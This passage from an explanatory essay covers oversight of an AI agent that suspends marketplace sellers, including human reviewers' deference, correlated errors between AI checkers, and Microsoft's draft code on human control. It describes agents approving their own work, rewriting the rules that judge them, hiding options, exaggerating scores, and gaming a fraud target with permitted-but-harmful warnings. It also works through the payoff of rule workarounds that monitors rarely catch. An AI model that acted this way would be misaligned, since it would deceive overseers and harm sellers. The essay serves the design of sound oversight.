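| Logic-monopoly proposal | An agent approves its own work | Checkers share the agent's mistakes |
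| AgentCity | An agent rewrites the rules used to judge it | The panel both changes the constitution and punishes |
| Separate choice of options | An agent hides alternatives from the person deciding | An agent exaggerates its scores |
| Five planes | Permitted steps add up to a forbidden result | The company writes an unfair policy, or someone takes over the checkpoint |

The designs differ in how much they rely on a single component. On the bicycle marketplace, the payment system might allow a three-day delay, the account system a one-day suspension and the advertising system the removal of a promotion. All three on the busiest weekend of the year could ruin a small shop, and only a checkpoint that checks their combined effect would catch this. But whoever controls that checkpoint controls every decision. Tallam acknowledges that this would be catastrophic and relies on auditors to rerun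 decisions and find any that don't follow from the recorded policy.

The architecture protects a company from its agent, but rerunning decisions doesn't help sellers if the company's policy is itself unfair. If the marketplace's policy allowed the agent to suspend anyone who complained twice, the checkpoint would approve and record each suspension.

The marketplace can have one checkpoint authorise each sanction and an independent body review it afterwards. It is harder to decide whether that body should be able to suspend a rule as well as reverse individual sanctions. Australian tribunals could only cancel one debt at a time, which let Robodebt continue for years. But if the review body could write new rules, it would start to combine deciding with reviewing. A sensible compromise is to let it suspend a rule until the marketplace's rule-makers write a replacement.

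### When people catch a machine's mistakes

Any suspension longer than a day depends on a reviewer who is willing to disagree with the agent. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's suggested ratings, and 12 of those suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

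People defer much less in other settings. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, participants in one laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed a risk tool 70 per cent of the time.

Reviewers who often disagree with the agent may still review badly. *Man and machine* reports that some judges outperformed an algorithm, but also that race helped predict when judges departed from its sentencing advice. The marketplace could measure review quality directly by mixing in old cases with known answers and attaching wrong verdicts to some of them. If reviewers uphold 12 of 20 wrong verdicts, the review is failing, even if they often overrule the agent elsewhere.

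The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took a little extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. Reversing a suspension should therefore take no more forms or signatures than upholding it. Michigan's consultants had proposed requiring more for a reversal.

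Explaining an AI's decision can make people rely on the AI too much, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The paper also cites research in which explanations helped because checking the answer was much easier than working it out. For example, a reviewer can easily check the explanation "These three photographs match another shop's", but "This account resembles known fraudsters" gives them nothing to verify, though it sounds informative.

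People also rely less on the machine if they form their own view before seeing its recommendation, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The marketplace could give reviewers the complaints, delivery records and the seller's reply first, and show them the agent's verdict only after they enter their own. This takes longer, so it suits suspensions better than short payment delays. The order matters because later help may not undo a first impression. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it difficult to usefully help human judges who already had an answer from an AI they knew was usually right.

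*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and another in which they relied on it less. Either way, some mistakes take longer than 20 seconds to catch, because the reviewer has to telephone the seller and read her invoices. If the agent refers 900 cases a week and each needs ten minutes, the marketplace needs five reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on cases. If the agent starts referring 1,800, those reviewers have only five minutes for each case. The marketplace should therefore limit the number of sanctions the agent can start to the number its reviewers can properly examine.

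Reviewers also need the authority to say no without harming their careers, and the EU's rules on platform work now try to guarantee this. The career risk is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, where participants have no promotion to lose. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often marketplace reviewers would miss mistakes.

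Occasionally rejecting an agent's decisions achieves little if the agent keeps making the same mistake. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents advised shoppers while the platform and its sellers exploited the agents' weaknesses. When shoppers ignored the advice 10 to 20 per cent of the time and chose the best product instead, the harm fell by only 9 to 20 per cent. When they did so half the time, it fell by 59 per cent. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same error should be able to pause the rule behind it instead of correcting each case.

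### Why a second AI may miss the same mistake

A second AI can check every sanction within seconds, but it adds little if it shares the first one's errors, as with the two payment checkers described earlier. If each checker is wrong one time in ten, the chance that both get the same decision wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where *p* is 0.1 and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones.

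*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation among AI judges picking the better of two answers. The table applies some of the paper's figures to the two imaginary checkers.

| The two checkers | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Average pair in a group of ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 2.9% |
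| Average pair among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Exact copies | 1 | 10.0% |

Larger panels have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information as *n* correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models to only 1.4. Those three were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

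Choosing a model from another company helps less than we might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent if they had guessed at random. Sharing a developer raised this rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. But accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

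A related model is still a poor reviewer. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Using a different type of AI may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that the two types' errors were also correlated.

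A weaker but less similar model can catch some mistakes that a strong one misses. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the open-weight judges were wrong about a third of the time and the three leading models about 8 per cent of the time. By the same kind of calculation, two leading models would both be wrong in about 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with about 3.6 per cent for a leading model and an open-weight one. But the open-weight model would also object to about a third of the leading model's correct decisions, and human reviewers would have to sort through those objections.

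These tests used exam questions and pairs of written answers, so the correlations could be higher or lower for decisions about sellers. The marketplace can measure these correlations on its own past cases. Two models that read the same misleading complaint can easily make the same mistake, so the marketplace can also give the second model evidence the first didn't have, such as the seller's explanation.

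### Microsoft's draft code

All these arrangements restrict the agent from outside. Microsoft has also drafted rules for how its models should behave when they reach a restriction. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the September draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

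The second requirement matters because no list of limits is complete. If the marketplace tells its agent to halve fraud within a month, the agent might find that sending a suspect forty warnings a day drives them away. The assignment doesn't forbid this, since warnings need no approval. An agent that followed the spirit of Microsoft's draft would report that it can't reach the target by permitted means and leave people to change the target or the rule.

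Training could instead teach models to work around the rules, and the broken promises in the o3 tests give this concern some support. If a finished task scores 1, an honest failure scores 0 and monitors catch one workaround in ten, the penalty for a workaround must exceed 9 points before honest failure scores better on average. If an honest failure scores 0.5, a penalty of just over 4 is enough. A developer who wants models to stop at the rules should therefore reward them for reporting that they are stuck.

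Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there are no results yet. The marketplace should still be able to cancel the agent's credentials, because a promise to accept shutdown is least reliable when training has gone wrong. The agent's obedience also doesn't protect sellers from the marketplace's managers. If they order the agent to suspend a critic, accepting human control could make it more likely to comply, and the critic would still need an independent appeal.

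### What separation costs

Waiting for a reviewer can leave buyers exposed to fraud. If a fraudulent shop costs buyers 2,000 a day and a one-day suspension costs an innocent seller 143, suspending a shop before the review reduces the expected loss when the chance of fraud is above 6.7 per cent. But at a 10 per cent chance, nine of every ten suspended sellers would be innocent. The marketplace should compensate them, which is fair and gives it a reason to improve the agent's accuracy.

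The same arithmetic doesn't justify immediate expulsion, because a suspended shop already can't sell anything and expelling it gives buyers no further protection. A seller who turns out to be innocent loses about 2,000 during a two-week suspension. She needs a quick appeal and compensation, neither of which requires giving the agent more power.

Sanctions that expire automatically will let some abuse through. If reviewers miss the deadline for 10 suspensions in a week and 8 of those shops are fraudulent, reopening those 8 costs buyers 16,000 a day. Fraudsters may also learn to act just before a holiday, when fewer reviewers are working. The marketplace can keep reviewers on call at those times, which is expensive but probably cheaper than the fraud.

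Safeguards can also be too strict. In tests by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, two of the strictest settings stopped every attack by blocking every recommendation. Well-designed automatic limits can interfere much less with an agent's work. Tallam cites CaMeL, a defence that restricts where an agent can send data. An agent using it completed 77 per cent of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Human approval is harder to scale, and Tallam warns that people who receive too many requests with too little context will approve them automatically.

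Dividing the work also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. If the agent suspends a seller, a reviewer extends the suspension and the appeal body upholds it, each can blame the others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. Courts and tribunals may settle this in some cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

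The simplest rule for sellers is that the marketplace is responsible for the whole process and settles any internal blame afterwards. Its log should record who approved each step, how long they had, and what the agent showed them. Otherwise, the marketplace could blame a reviewer who had five minutes for missing a problem that would have taken twenty to find.
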